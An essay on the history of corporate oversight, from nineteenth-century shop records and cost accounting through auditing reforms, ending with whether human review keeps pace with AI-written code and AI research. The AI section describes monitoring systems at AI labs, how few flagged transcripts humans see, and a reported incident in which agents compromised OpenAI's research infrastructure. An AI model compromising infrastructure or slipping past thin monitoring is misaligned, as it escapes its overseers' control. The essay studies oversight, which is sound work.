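In 1887, the Scovill Manufacturing Company, a Connecticut brass company with about a thousand employees, had no printed shop rules. Its treasurer, M. L. Sperry, thought that such rules did not "amount to anything" unless somebody was always there to enforce them, and that a company with such a person did not need the rules. Scovill instead put a foreman in charge of each department and trusted him to dismiss anyone who did not work hard enough.

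In *Investing in Information*, the management historian JoAnne Yates (1991) explains that before about 1850, the owners of most American firms recorded what they bought and sold but almost nothing about the work itself, because they supervised it in person. This was reasonable for Scovill in 1850, when it had 157 employees, but by 1916 it had about 12,000.

Yates's book *Control through Communication* compares Scovill with the Illinois Central Railroad and the explosives maker Du Pont. The Illinois Central was at one point the longest railroad in the country, but its managers relied on personal leadership and collected little more information than they needed to prevent accidents, theft and cash shortages. They could run it this way because the railroad had less competition than eastern lines and earned extra money by selling land Congress had granted it.

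Stuyvesant Fish, a financier who became the railroad's president in 1887, wanted much more detailed figures. According to *A Very Different Age*, he complained of "an absence of system in the organization as a whole" and wanted the railroad to run smoothly even if any one man left. His managers resisted. But profits were falling, and the new federal commission was demanding reports, so the company had to collect much of the information anyway. Public oversight helped improve the company's internal control.

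### Making records easy to find

Even a company that wrote everything down could have trouble using its records. In the 1880s Scovill copied its outgoing letters into bound books in order of date, filling five 1,000-page books a year early in the decade and ten in 1886. It kept incoming letters in separate boxes. A clerk reviewing the company's dealings with one customer might have to search several books and boxes.

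In December 1913 its headquarters told its New York store that it could not readily find the terms it had given a customer in 1908. A few days later it announced a new filing system, which depended on several inventions:

1. An experienced typist could produce about 75 words a minute, compared with 25 by hand.
2. Carbon paper had existed since early in the nineteenth century, but ordinary pens tore it. With a typewriter, a clerk could make a letter and several loose copies at once.
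3. Loose copies could go into a folder with the customer's replies. Vertical files, which store folders upright in drawers, reached American businesses in 1893.

A clerk could now pull out one folder and read the whole exchange. This required some discipline from letter writers. Scovill told the New York store to keep each letter to one subject and put the customer's name at the top, and had to repeat the instruction a few days later.

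Printed forms did something similar for figures. If every department wrote its labor costs in the same box, a clerk could add them up without reading through each report, and would notice an empty box. Stencil duplicators then let Scovill give every foreman a copy of each new instruction. Before that, most foremen initialed a shared copy, passed it on and relied on memory.

The files also affected what people wrote. Scovill's managers began to confirm conversations in writing, sometimes to protect themselves. In 1918 the foreman of the casting shop, arguing with the research department over weekly reports, wrote that he wanted to "go down on record" with his position. No such memos between equals at Scovill's Connecticut works survive from before 1914. That is partly because nobody had a good place to keep them, but Yates thinks the files probably also encouraged people to write more.

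### Equipment without a theory of management

Du Pont shows that a company could install new equipment and gain little control over its distant sales agents. In 1856 it installed a private telegraph line, which it used to confirm orders and arrange deliveries of gunpowder. It could also have used the telegraph to stop the agents from cutting prices without permission, but it was still quarreling with them about this near the end of the century.

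The Repauno Chemical Company, which Du Pont partly owned, required its agents to consult the home office before matching a competitor's price. In 1888 Du Pont's own agent in Chicago, E. S. Rice, mocked his counterpart at Repauno for having to ask. Du Pont later found Rice's methods inefficient and adopted Repauno's as its model. Both companies had the telegraph, but only Repauno's managers had decided that headquarters should control prices.

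Engineers and factory managers began developing a theory that called for such control, known as systematic management, in the 1880s. Its advocates, the systematizers, wanted managers to write down the best procedure for every task and regularly collect and compare figures on the results. *Evolving Information Use in Firms, 1850-1920* (Yates, 1992) treats the theory as a third cause of the change, alongside cheaper equipment and the needs of growing firms. Henry Metcalfe, an Army captain and early advocate, was trying out new systems of accountability at the Frankford Arsenal around 1880. Magazines and consultants spread the ideas, and a filing cabinet became a sign that a company was modern.

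John Goss, the son of one of Sperry's colleagues, brought the theory to Scovill. In 1905 he reported that departments were recording employees' hours inconsistently, at some cost to the company. He recommended a single method for all of them, with the rules printed in every payroll book. He ran one of the departments himself, so he was proposing to give up some of his own authority.

The effect of Goss's beliefs is hard to separate from that of Scovill's growth. But Sperry had rejected written rules when the company already had a thousand workers, and Goss was issuing written orders within a single department by 1905. Yates therefore thinks that the change in beliefs mattered as much as size. She also cites the economist Masahiko Aoki's finding that Japanese firms relied more on conversation between departments and less on written reports to superiors, so growing companies had more than one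 way to get the better coordination they needed.

The theory could also lead managers to collect more than they could use. By 1919 Goss's office was receiving more than 200 kinds of routine report. E. H. Davis, whom Scovill had hired to set up a statistics office, found that some were obsolete and others could not be compared. The wire mill, for instance, reported weekly, so its figures did not add up to monthly totals. Davis had no authority to make the mill change. His inquiries and pressure to cut costs after the First World War reduced the number to about 50 by 1921.

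### Finding the division that is failing

A company that spins and weaves its own cloth instead of buying it has no purchase price to go by, so its managers have to calculate the cost. *Managing by Remote Control* (Johnson 1991) describes how Lyman Mills, a Massachusetts cotton manufacturer founded in the 1840s, calculated the cost of labor and cotton per pound of output for each department. If the cost of spinning rose while the price of cotton and the cost of weaving stayed the same, managers knew to look at the spinning room.

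Cost accounting of this kind is less useful for comparing departments that make different things. It costs more to make a pound of dye than a pound of paint, but this does not mean that the dye works is badly run. Du Pont faced the problem as it diversified from explosives into paints, plastics and dyes. In 1914 Donaldson Brown, an electrical engineer with no formal training in finance, devised a measure that he called return on investment, according to Hagley's *The Father of ROI* (2015). It is the product of two ratios:

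return on investment = (profit ÷ sales) × (sales ÷ investment)

The first ratio, the margin, is the profit on each dollar of sales. The second, turnover, is annual sales per dollar invested in buildings, equipment, inventory and other assets. Multiplying the two cancels out sales and gives profit divided by investment, but the separate ratios help show where a problem lies.

Suppose a company has three divisions (in millions of dollars):

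| Division | Sales | Profit | Investment | Margin | Turnover | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paints | 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 10% | 2.0 | 20% |
| Plastics | 8 | 1.2 | 16 | 15% | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Dyes | 8 | 0.4 | 2 | 5% | 4.0 | 20% |
| Whole company | 26 | 2.6 | 23 | 10% | 1.1 | 11.3% |

Plastics has the highest profit and margin of any division but by far the lowest return, because it uses so much capital to produce its sales. The next step is to break down that $16 million of capital. Suppose that $5 million is buildings and machinery, $1 million is money that customers owe, and $10 million is inventory, which is more than a year's sales. If the division could manage with $2 million of inventory, its investment would fall to $8 million and its return would double to 15 percent.

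The figures cannot show why the inventory is so large. The manager may have ordered carelessly, or he may be preparing to supply a new customer. Headquarters still has to ask him, but it knows which manager to ask and what to ask about.

Du Pont soon required a forecast of this return for every major investment. In 1919 it opened a room near its executives' offices where large charts showed each business's sales, earnings, assets and return, with ten years of history. The room had 350 charts by 1950, according to Hagley's *The DuPont Company's Chart Room* (2015). Executives without time to read every report could see when the slope of a line changed.

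### General Motors runs out of room for its parts

In early 1920 the car divisions of General Motors bought materials largely as they pleased. Managers mainly wanted enough stock to keep production from stopping and thought they had to order far in advance, according to *Inventory Control*, an engineering paper on the company's methods. The advised limit on inventories was $150 million, but they reached $168 million in April, $185 million in June and $209 million in October, as Old Cars Weekly's *GM survived 1920 despite flamboyant leadership* recounts. Headquarters knew how large the inventories were but could not make the divisions keep to the limit.

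Demand for cars collapsed that fall, leaving the company short of cash and with materials it could not use. Its founder, William Durant, lost control in November. Pierre du Pont, whose family company had a large stake in General Motors, replaced him. Brown moved to General Motors in 1921 as vice president of finance. The divisions now had to forecast their production and could order materials no more than about three months ahead.

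In 1920 the company made about 31,900 cars a month and held about $5,548 of inventory for each. By 1922 it was making 45,000 a month and held $2,530 of inventory for each, according to Financial History (2015). The drop overstates what the new controls achieved, because American wholesale prices fell by more than a third over the same period, which could alone explain well over half of it. But the company was also building about 40 percent more cars, so the remaining improvement was substantial.

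Then in 1924 the usual spring rise in sales did not arrive, and dealers had too many unsold cars. The company had learned to monitor the materials in its factories but had paid less attention to the cars it had already shipped. Alfred Sloan, then president, ordered the divisions to cut production and lay off workers. According to The Auto Channel, workers bore much of the hardship, and this became the pattern in later downturns.

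General Motors then had its dealers report their sales and unsold cars every ten days, and the divisions used these reports to revise their monthly forecasts. The company had taken about five years and gone through two crises to build a system that followed cars from the supplier to the customer. That was fast compared with the spread of railroad couplers, partly because General Motors had lost a great deal of its own money and could impose the remedy on its own divisions without waiting for competitors or Congress.

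### The cost of keeping records

All this required many clerks. Census figures show about 877,000 clerical workers in the United States in 1900 and 4.3 million in 1930. The whole workforce grew by about two-thirds in that time, so the clerical share rose from 3 percent to about 9 percent. Inflation-adjusted capital in the office equipment industry grew even faster, from $10 million in 1879 to $455 million in 1929, according to Yates's 1992 paper.

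These figures give some idea of the scale, though they include a lot of work unrelated to oversight, such as typing letters to customers. At Scovill, one clerk, about a fifth of Davis's staff, worked full time compiling one group of production reports.

Low pay for clerks helped keep down the cost of handling information. Companies increasingly hired women, whom they paid less than men, and wages for all clerks fell relative to those of manufacturing workers. Yates believes that without cheaper ways of handling information, large companies might have stayed smaller or found other ways to coordinate their work.

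### Discipline and the limits of counting

Companies used these records to discipline workers as well as to correct mistakes. Lyman Mills compared the output of individual workers doing the same job, partly because those on a fixed wage had less reason to work quickly than those paid by the piece. The workers had no comparable figures on their managers.

Written procedures restrained some people who had power over workers. Foremen at Scovill had been free to decide what to pay each worker, and *A Very Different Age* describes how systematic management reduced that kind of autonomy. Companies could also count injuries. In 1917, a report on accidents from Scovill's hospital used 17,000 punched cards. But companies did not have to prevent the injuries they counted, and workers with grievances could not demand to see the cards.

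Another objection is that the figures misled the managers who relied on them. Johnson imagines a purchasing agent in Baltimore who earns a bonus by buying the cheapest resin. The resin clogs the machines at the company's factory in Cleveland and causes defective parts. The accounts record a saving in Baltimore and higher costs in Cleveland, but not that the agent's decision caused those costs, so headquarters may outsource Cleveland's work to a poorer country to save money.

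Managers can also raise reported profit without improving the business. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million a year and sells 10,000 machines. If it makes 10,000 machines, its accountants assign $100 of the fixed costs to each and deduct the full $1 million from that year's revenue. If it makes 20,000 and still sells 10,000, they assign only $50 to each machine, deduct $500,000, and count the other $500,000 as part of the value of the unsold machines. Reported profit is $500,000 higher, although the company has sold no more machines and has spent money making 10,000 that nobody has ordered.

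Johnson thinks the early users of these measures avoided this mistake. Before 1920, Du Pont's top managers looked at return on investment but judged their plant managers on safety, product quality, timely delivery and the use of labor and materials. By 1925, Du Pont and General Motors were also using return on investment to judge the heads of whole divisions. In his account, the serious harm began in the 1950s, when companies imposed financial targets on employees much lower in the hierarchy, who could meet them by postponing maintenance or making unwanted goods.

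He blames this practice for part of the later decline of American manufacturing. His evidence is mostly individual cases, such as a machine-tool maker that went bankrupt after a conglomerate bought it, and it is hard to separate the effect of bad targets from that of foreign competition. It is safer to conclude only that a measure that works well for finding problems may stop working once people's pay depends on it.

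### Who checked the managers?

Shareholders depended on managers for information much as managers depended on foremen. This mattered less when the people who financed a manufacturer also ran it, but after 1900 manufacturers began to sell shares to the public in large numbers. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means estimated that managers effectively controlled 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder owned enough to overrule them.

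The main remedy was the independent audit, in which an outside accountant examines a company's records and gives an opinion on whether its financial statements are fair. Britain began requiring company audits in 1844, dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900. In the United States, investment bankers encouraged manufacturers to publish audited statements to raise money more cheaply, but no general federal law required them to.

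That changed after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 required most companies selling new securities to the public to provide audited statements. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended regular reporting to companies listed on stock exchanges and created the Securities and Exchange Commission to enforce the rules. Many large companies already had auditors, so the laws mattered mostly because they brought audits to the others and gave investors a regulator. The laws came about thirty years after manufacturers first turned to public investors in large numbers.

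Within five years a fraud at McKesson and Robbins, a large drug company, showed how weak an audit could be. The company's president, known as F. Donald Coster, was Philip Musica, a convicted swindler. He and his brothers, who also used false names, invented a trade in raw drugs, with forged invoices, imaginary customers and stock supposedly held in Canadian warehouses. At the end of 1937 the company reported assets of about $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist.

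The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had compared McKesson and Robbins's documents with each other and found that they agreed. McCallum's clerks had checked reports in much the same way, but those reports came from different people, whereas one family had produced the documents the auditors compared. The auditors had not visited the warehouses or asked customers to confirm what they owed, and the profession's standards did not then require them to.

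The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, grew suspicious and exposed the fraud in late 1938. The following year the accountants' professional body told its members to observe the counting of inventory and to confirm with customers what they owed, wherever practicable and reasonable. Some auditors had already done both, so the profession had a workable remedy, but it took a scandal to make it standard.

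These procedures work best for things an auditor can count or ask an outsider to confirm. Enron, a Houston energy company, reported profits that were much harder to check. It recorded the estimated future profit on some long-term contracts as soon as it signed them, and used partnerships run by its chief financial officer to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew about many of these arrangements. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a strong reason not to offend Enron.

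Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its shares had been worth more than $60 billion a year earlier, and many of its employees lost retirement savings as well as their jobs. The accounting profession had decades more experience and far more staff than in 1938, but companies had found new ways to hide losses, and auditors had new reasons to overlook them.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial statements, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. It also gave committees of independent directors the power to hire and pay the auditors of listed companies. In 1940, after the McKesson and Robbins fraud, the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended that directors from outside management nominate the auditor.

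The act also created a board to inspect the auditing firms. Before then, the large firms reviewed one another. In 2001, Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen's auditing practice and gave it a clean report.

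## Is the checking of AI work falling behind?

Programmers review one another's work, as the large accounting firms did before 2002. A programmer who wants to change a company's code submits a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove. A colleague reads it, asks for any corrections and approves it, and someone then merges the change into the shared code. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little help, can now write entire pull requests, but a person can still read only a limited amount of code in a day.

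### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence comes from one mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

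The study compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because the developers who took up AI first were already more productive. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect of AI is the increase from 22 to 26, about 18 percent.

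By April 2026, ten months after the order, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The study's main estimate is that developers' own use of AI accounted for an increase of about 1.5 times, though its stricter methods gave smaller figures. The rest of the rise came for all developers at once in early 2026, and the study could not measure how much of it AI had caused.

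The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had handled before:

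| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no reviewer read rose ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Such approvals can be careful, since a correct change may need no comment, but the pattern suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention and divided it among more changes.

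The company replaced much of the lost human reading with automated review, in which an AI system reads the change and reports possible defects. The share of pull requests reviewed this way rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and it passed the share reviewed by humans within months of the order. Late in the period the company also began to let software approve some changes. The study did not test how good the automated reviewers were, so it does not show whether they made up for the lost human reading.

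After delays peaked in 2025, the company sped up by letting a larger share of its changes skip written review by a person, not by reviewing each one faster. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first work on them to the end, and this figure fell in early 2026. Among pull requests that received a written comment from a person, the same measure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

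### What a flat rate of reversals can show

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. One might expect it to have risen if reviewers had been missing many more serious mistakes. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than to submit a new feature.

The company tripled its volume without spending a growing share of its effort on reversals, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The human reviews it gave up may not have been catching much.

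But a reversal happens only if someone notices a mistake, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. An invented example shows how a flat rate could hide a serious decline:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 10,000 | 31,000 |
| Changes with a serious mistake | 300 (3%) | 1,860 (6%) |
| Mistakes someone notices | 200 (two-thirds) | 620 (one-third) |
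| Changes reversed, half of those noticed | 100 (1%) | 310 (1%) |
| Mistakes nobody has noticed | 100 | 1,240 |

If mistakes became twice as common and people noticed them half as often, the rate of reversals would stay at 1 percent. The study doesn't show that this happened, but it doesn't rule it out.

The researchers also estimated that bug fixes per developer grew by 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones. The researchers could not tell which, because they lacked the company's records of reported problems. They also had no measure of service failures, or of how hard the code would be to change a few years later.

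The company was an unusually favorable place to use AI because it put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. A typical company probably has less code to review, though it may also have fewer resources for reviewing it.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their reviews, so outsiders can measure both. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. Between those periods, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. By the end, they found traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests, which is a minimum because many programmers who use AI leave no trace of it.

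Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with AI use.

This difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight instead of each pull request. Suppose one programmer submits 90 AI-written changes, of which colleagues review 60 percent, and nine others submit 10 each, of which colleagues review 80 percent. Colleagues have then reviewed 70 percent of all the changes, but the average of the ten programmers' review rates is 78 percent. In the real data, the lower rate for AI-written changes seems to come from a minority of very productive contributors. Reviewers were apparently no less careful with a typical programmer's work when AI had helped write it.

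Weighting each contributor equally is better for finding out whether reviewers neglect code because AI wrote it. But a program's users depend on all of its code, including the large part that a few prolific people submitted, so the unweighted rate is a better guide to how much unreviewed code those users are running.

The most prolific accounts received the least review. The study identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, apparently with automation tools. People reviewed about half of such accounts' work in early 2024 and less than 30 percent of it in the later period. Among projects active throughout, the later rate was about 40 percent, so some of the decline came from a change in which projects were counted. The researchers chose these accounts by volume alone, so conventional software may have produced some of their work.

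Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for AI-written changes and to 46 percent for other changes. This may overstate the loss of attention, because AI tends to produce longer code and a longer change does not always need more comments. The rate would have fallen to about 35 percent if reviewers had written as many comments as before while the amount of code nearly tripled. Reviewers may therefore have been working as hard as ever, even though their effort covered a much smaller share of the code.

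### What the laboratories report

Open-source projects are only a rough guide to the companies that build the most advanced AI, which keep most of their code private. Two of these companies have published figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But the count still matters for oversight, because somebody has to check the extra lines whether or not they accomplish anything. The company acknowledged that "human code review has become a new bottleneck."

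Many Anthropic employees believed that Claude's code had become about as good as human code. Even if they are right, eight times as much code with the same number of mistakes per line would contain eight times as many mistakes. The error rate would have to fall by seven-eighths to keep the total constant.

Claude also does a growing part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, set out ways to track this. By the company's estimate, Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this without understanding the work. The estimate is uncertain because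 Claude itself judged how much of each task it had done.

The same release suggests that people examine very little of this activity. According to a Chinese news report on it, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), one monitoring system checks what agents are about to do and can stop them. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions that Anthropic analyzed from August. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

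Most of the 100,000 flagged transcripts may be harmless, since a flag is only a reason to look again, and it is sensible to give people the worst cases first. But people see only one flagged transcript in 2,000, so finding the serious cases depends almost entirely on the software ranking them correctly. If it ranks a serious case 500th, a person may never read it.

At OpenAI, agents did less work in total than people until June 2026. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organization, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A researcher who only supervised would have had about 25 hours of agent activity to follow in each eight-hour day. Over the previous six months, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

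AI agents need help less often than they did. In a November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. If agents make fewer mistakes, their work needs less checking. But someone still has to find out which tasks succeeded, and reliability varies widely, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

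Fewer interventions can also mean that people are paying less attention. Anthropic's staff have been correcting Claude less often for a year, which the company takes as a sign that Claude's code works. Some researchers say they have lost touch with their own projects. One Anthropic employee wrote that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." These are individual remarks, and neither company has published a measure of how well its staff understand the work they approve.

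A company can also relieve its reviewers by slowing down, as OpenAI briefly did. On July 20 it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defenses and extended its monitoring. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra models, which moved the riskiest work into a more secure setting. The computing power used for this type of training on those models fell by 59 percent in the following week, but increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of the decline, so the total amount of work did not fall much.

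Outsiders can confirm only part of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research in the fall and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping its competitors. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

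### Rationing at arXiv

Software companies can add automated reviewers or hire more people, but an institution with few resources may have to limit how much work it accepts. arXiv posts scientific papers before journals have reviewed them. Its moderators screen out unsuitable work but do not check whether a paper's results are correct. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap in response to AI.

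Submissions still rose despite the limit, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). They might have risen further without it. But a limit on each person doesn't prevent growth in the number of people submitting, and most scientists write fewer than two papers a month anyway.

Rationing also has a drawback that automated review does not. A limit of two papers applies equally to a careful researcher with three good results and to someone submitting three weak ones. It spares moderators from having to tell them apart, which they no longer had time to do.

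### Reasons the gap may be smaller than it looks

Human review is growing more slowly than AI-assisted work in most of these figures. The figures do not show how much of the missing review was necessary, and some evidence suggests that people are adapting.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents wrote and these projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14 percent, about the same as for human-written ones. Programmers seem to have trusted the new tools too much at first and then returned to roughly their usual habits.

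In the same study, however, the developer who had requested the change was the only person to review it in 40 percent of agent-written pull requests. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Whether agents' work receives more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Such a reviewer has the same weakness as the dispatcher in the Canaan collision, who was checking his own message. A developer who has misunderstood the problem may approve code because it matches that misunderstanding.

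Much of the new code may also never affect anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads had not risen to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether the need for review grows with coding activity or with releases. Suppose a company increases its reviewing capacity by 50 percent, as the customer-support company did with its number of reviewers. It could do only a little over half of the necessary review if the need grew by 180 percent, as coding activity did at most, but would have capacity to spare if the need grew by 30 percent, as releases did.

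The truth is probably in between. Each release may contain more code than before, so 30 percent is likely too low. Slow review could also be one reason so little of the code reaches users, in which case the small rise in releases would be a symptom of the bottleneck.

Releases are an especially poor guide to how much checking AI research needs. Most code in a research laboratory runs experiments and never reaches a customer. But if a mistake in that code makes a bad training method look good, the company may use that method to build its next model.

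## Can AI systems supply the missing oversight?

Unlike a steam engine, which could not check train orders, an AI system that writes code can also review it. If AI reduced the effort of checking as quickly as it reduced the effort of other work, oversight capacity could keep up with demand. Some companies already rely on AI for checking. At the customer-support company that told its engineers to double their output, automated review covered 84 percent of pull requests by April 2026.

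In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking to fall behind anyway. In their model, growing computing power keeps lowering the cost of work, but checking that work depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly.

### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

The cost to automate a task is what it costs to have an AI agent do it:

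cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

A complex task in this sense, such as planning a business strategy, is one whose success depends on many things that are hard to measure. Available knowledge includes a company's private data as well as public information. Quadrupling computing power cuts the cost of automating every task by three-quarters.

The cost to verify a task is what it costs to have a person confirm that the result is good:

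cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is clear ÷ expert's experience

The time until the outcome is clear ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error, which stops a program from running, to years for an investment in a new company. An investor may need only a few hours to review a proposal, but a mistake can stay hidden for years, and the model includes that whole period in the cost. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

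It makes economic sense to give a task to an agent if automating it costs less than paying a person to do it. People can afford to verify the task if that costs less than the verification budget, the most that anyone will pay for the check. The model compares the shares of tasks that meet these two conditions:

measurability gap = share of tasks that agents can do − share of tasks that people can verify

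Suppose a software company has ten tasks. A person would charge $100 for any of them, and the company will pay up to $50 to verify each one. The costs below are invented.

| Task | Cost to automate now | After computing power quadruples | Cost to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a compiler error | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| Write a test for a function | $20 | $5 | $10 |
| Translate a program into another language | $80 | $20 | $30 |
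| Summarize customers' complaints | $60 | $15 | $90 |
| Make a slow program faster | $200 | $50 | $20 |
| Find the cause of a crash | $300 | $75 | $40 |
| Design a database to last ten years | $240 | $60 | $400 |
| Choose the next research project | $320 | $80 | $2,000 |
| Judge whether a new AI model is safe | $360 | $90 | $5,000 |
| Settle a dispute between two teams | $2,000 | $500 | $1,000 |

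At first, agents can do four of the tasks for less than $100 and people can verify five for less than $50, so the gap is minus 10 percentage points. After computing power quadruples, agents can do nine but people can still verify only five, so the gap rises to plus 40 points.

Agents can do unchecked work even when the gap is negative. At the start of the example, they could already summarize complaints more cheaply than a person, and nobody would pay to check the summaries. The formula subtracts one total from the other, so a task that is easy to verify but too hard for agents cancels out one that agents do unchecked. A more informative measure is the number of tasks that agents can do and people cannot afford to verify, which rises from one to four in the example.

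Catalini and colleagues worry that people's ability to verify work could also shrink, because junior employees gain experience by doing the routine tasks that companies now give to agents. They cite a finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers. If the next generation of experts had half as much experience and earned the same wage, every verification cost in the table would double, and people could afford to verify only three tasks. But less experienced experts would probably earn less, which would offset some of the increase.

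### Does verification have to take human time?

The model's pessimistic conclusion depends on tying verification to human time, which is partly a matter of definition. Once programmers have written an automatic test for something, the model classifies that check as execution, like writing the code, rather than as verification. Machines can then never take over much verification, because any check they do counts as execution. But a company that wants to catch mistakes cares about how much of the necessary checking machines can do well, whichever category it falls under.

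One extension of the model does allow AI to verify work, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. If AI could check any task in the example for $40, the company could afford to verify all ten. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence, because the AI checking the work might have the same blind spots as the AI that did it. They are more optimistic about what they call easy verification, where confirming an answer takes much less work than understanding how someone reached it. Mathematical proof is one of their examples.

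### What a proof checker does

Formal verification extends this advantage to software. It uses a computer to check a proof that a program or theorem satisfies an exact specification. Suppose a railroad wants to be sure that its signaling software never lets two trains into the same section of track. Someone has to write three things in a language such as Lean or Rocq, which are designed for this purpose:

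1. A model of the system, which lists the trains, the sections of track and every command the software can give.
2. The specification, which states that no section ever contains two trains.
3. The proof. It might show that no section contains two trains at the start, and that if this is true before a command, it is still true afterward. It must then remain true however many commands the software gives.

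The proof checker accepts each step of the proof only if it follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. The checker rejects the proof if it doesn't cover the command that lets a train reverse.

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker makes an AI system's tendency to invent things fairly harmless, because it rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. People need to trust only the checker, a small program, so nobody has to read the proof. The checker also examines every step equally strictly, whereas a human reviewer with too many pull requests may start approving them without much thought.

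### Proofs for 123 libraries

The main obstacle used to be the work of writing proofs. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic did this with Theorem, a verification firm.

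Programmers had already been testing these libraries by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs but cannot try every input, because even a 100-byte input has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values. A proof can cover all of them by reasoning about what the program does with any input.

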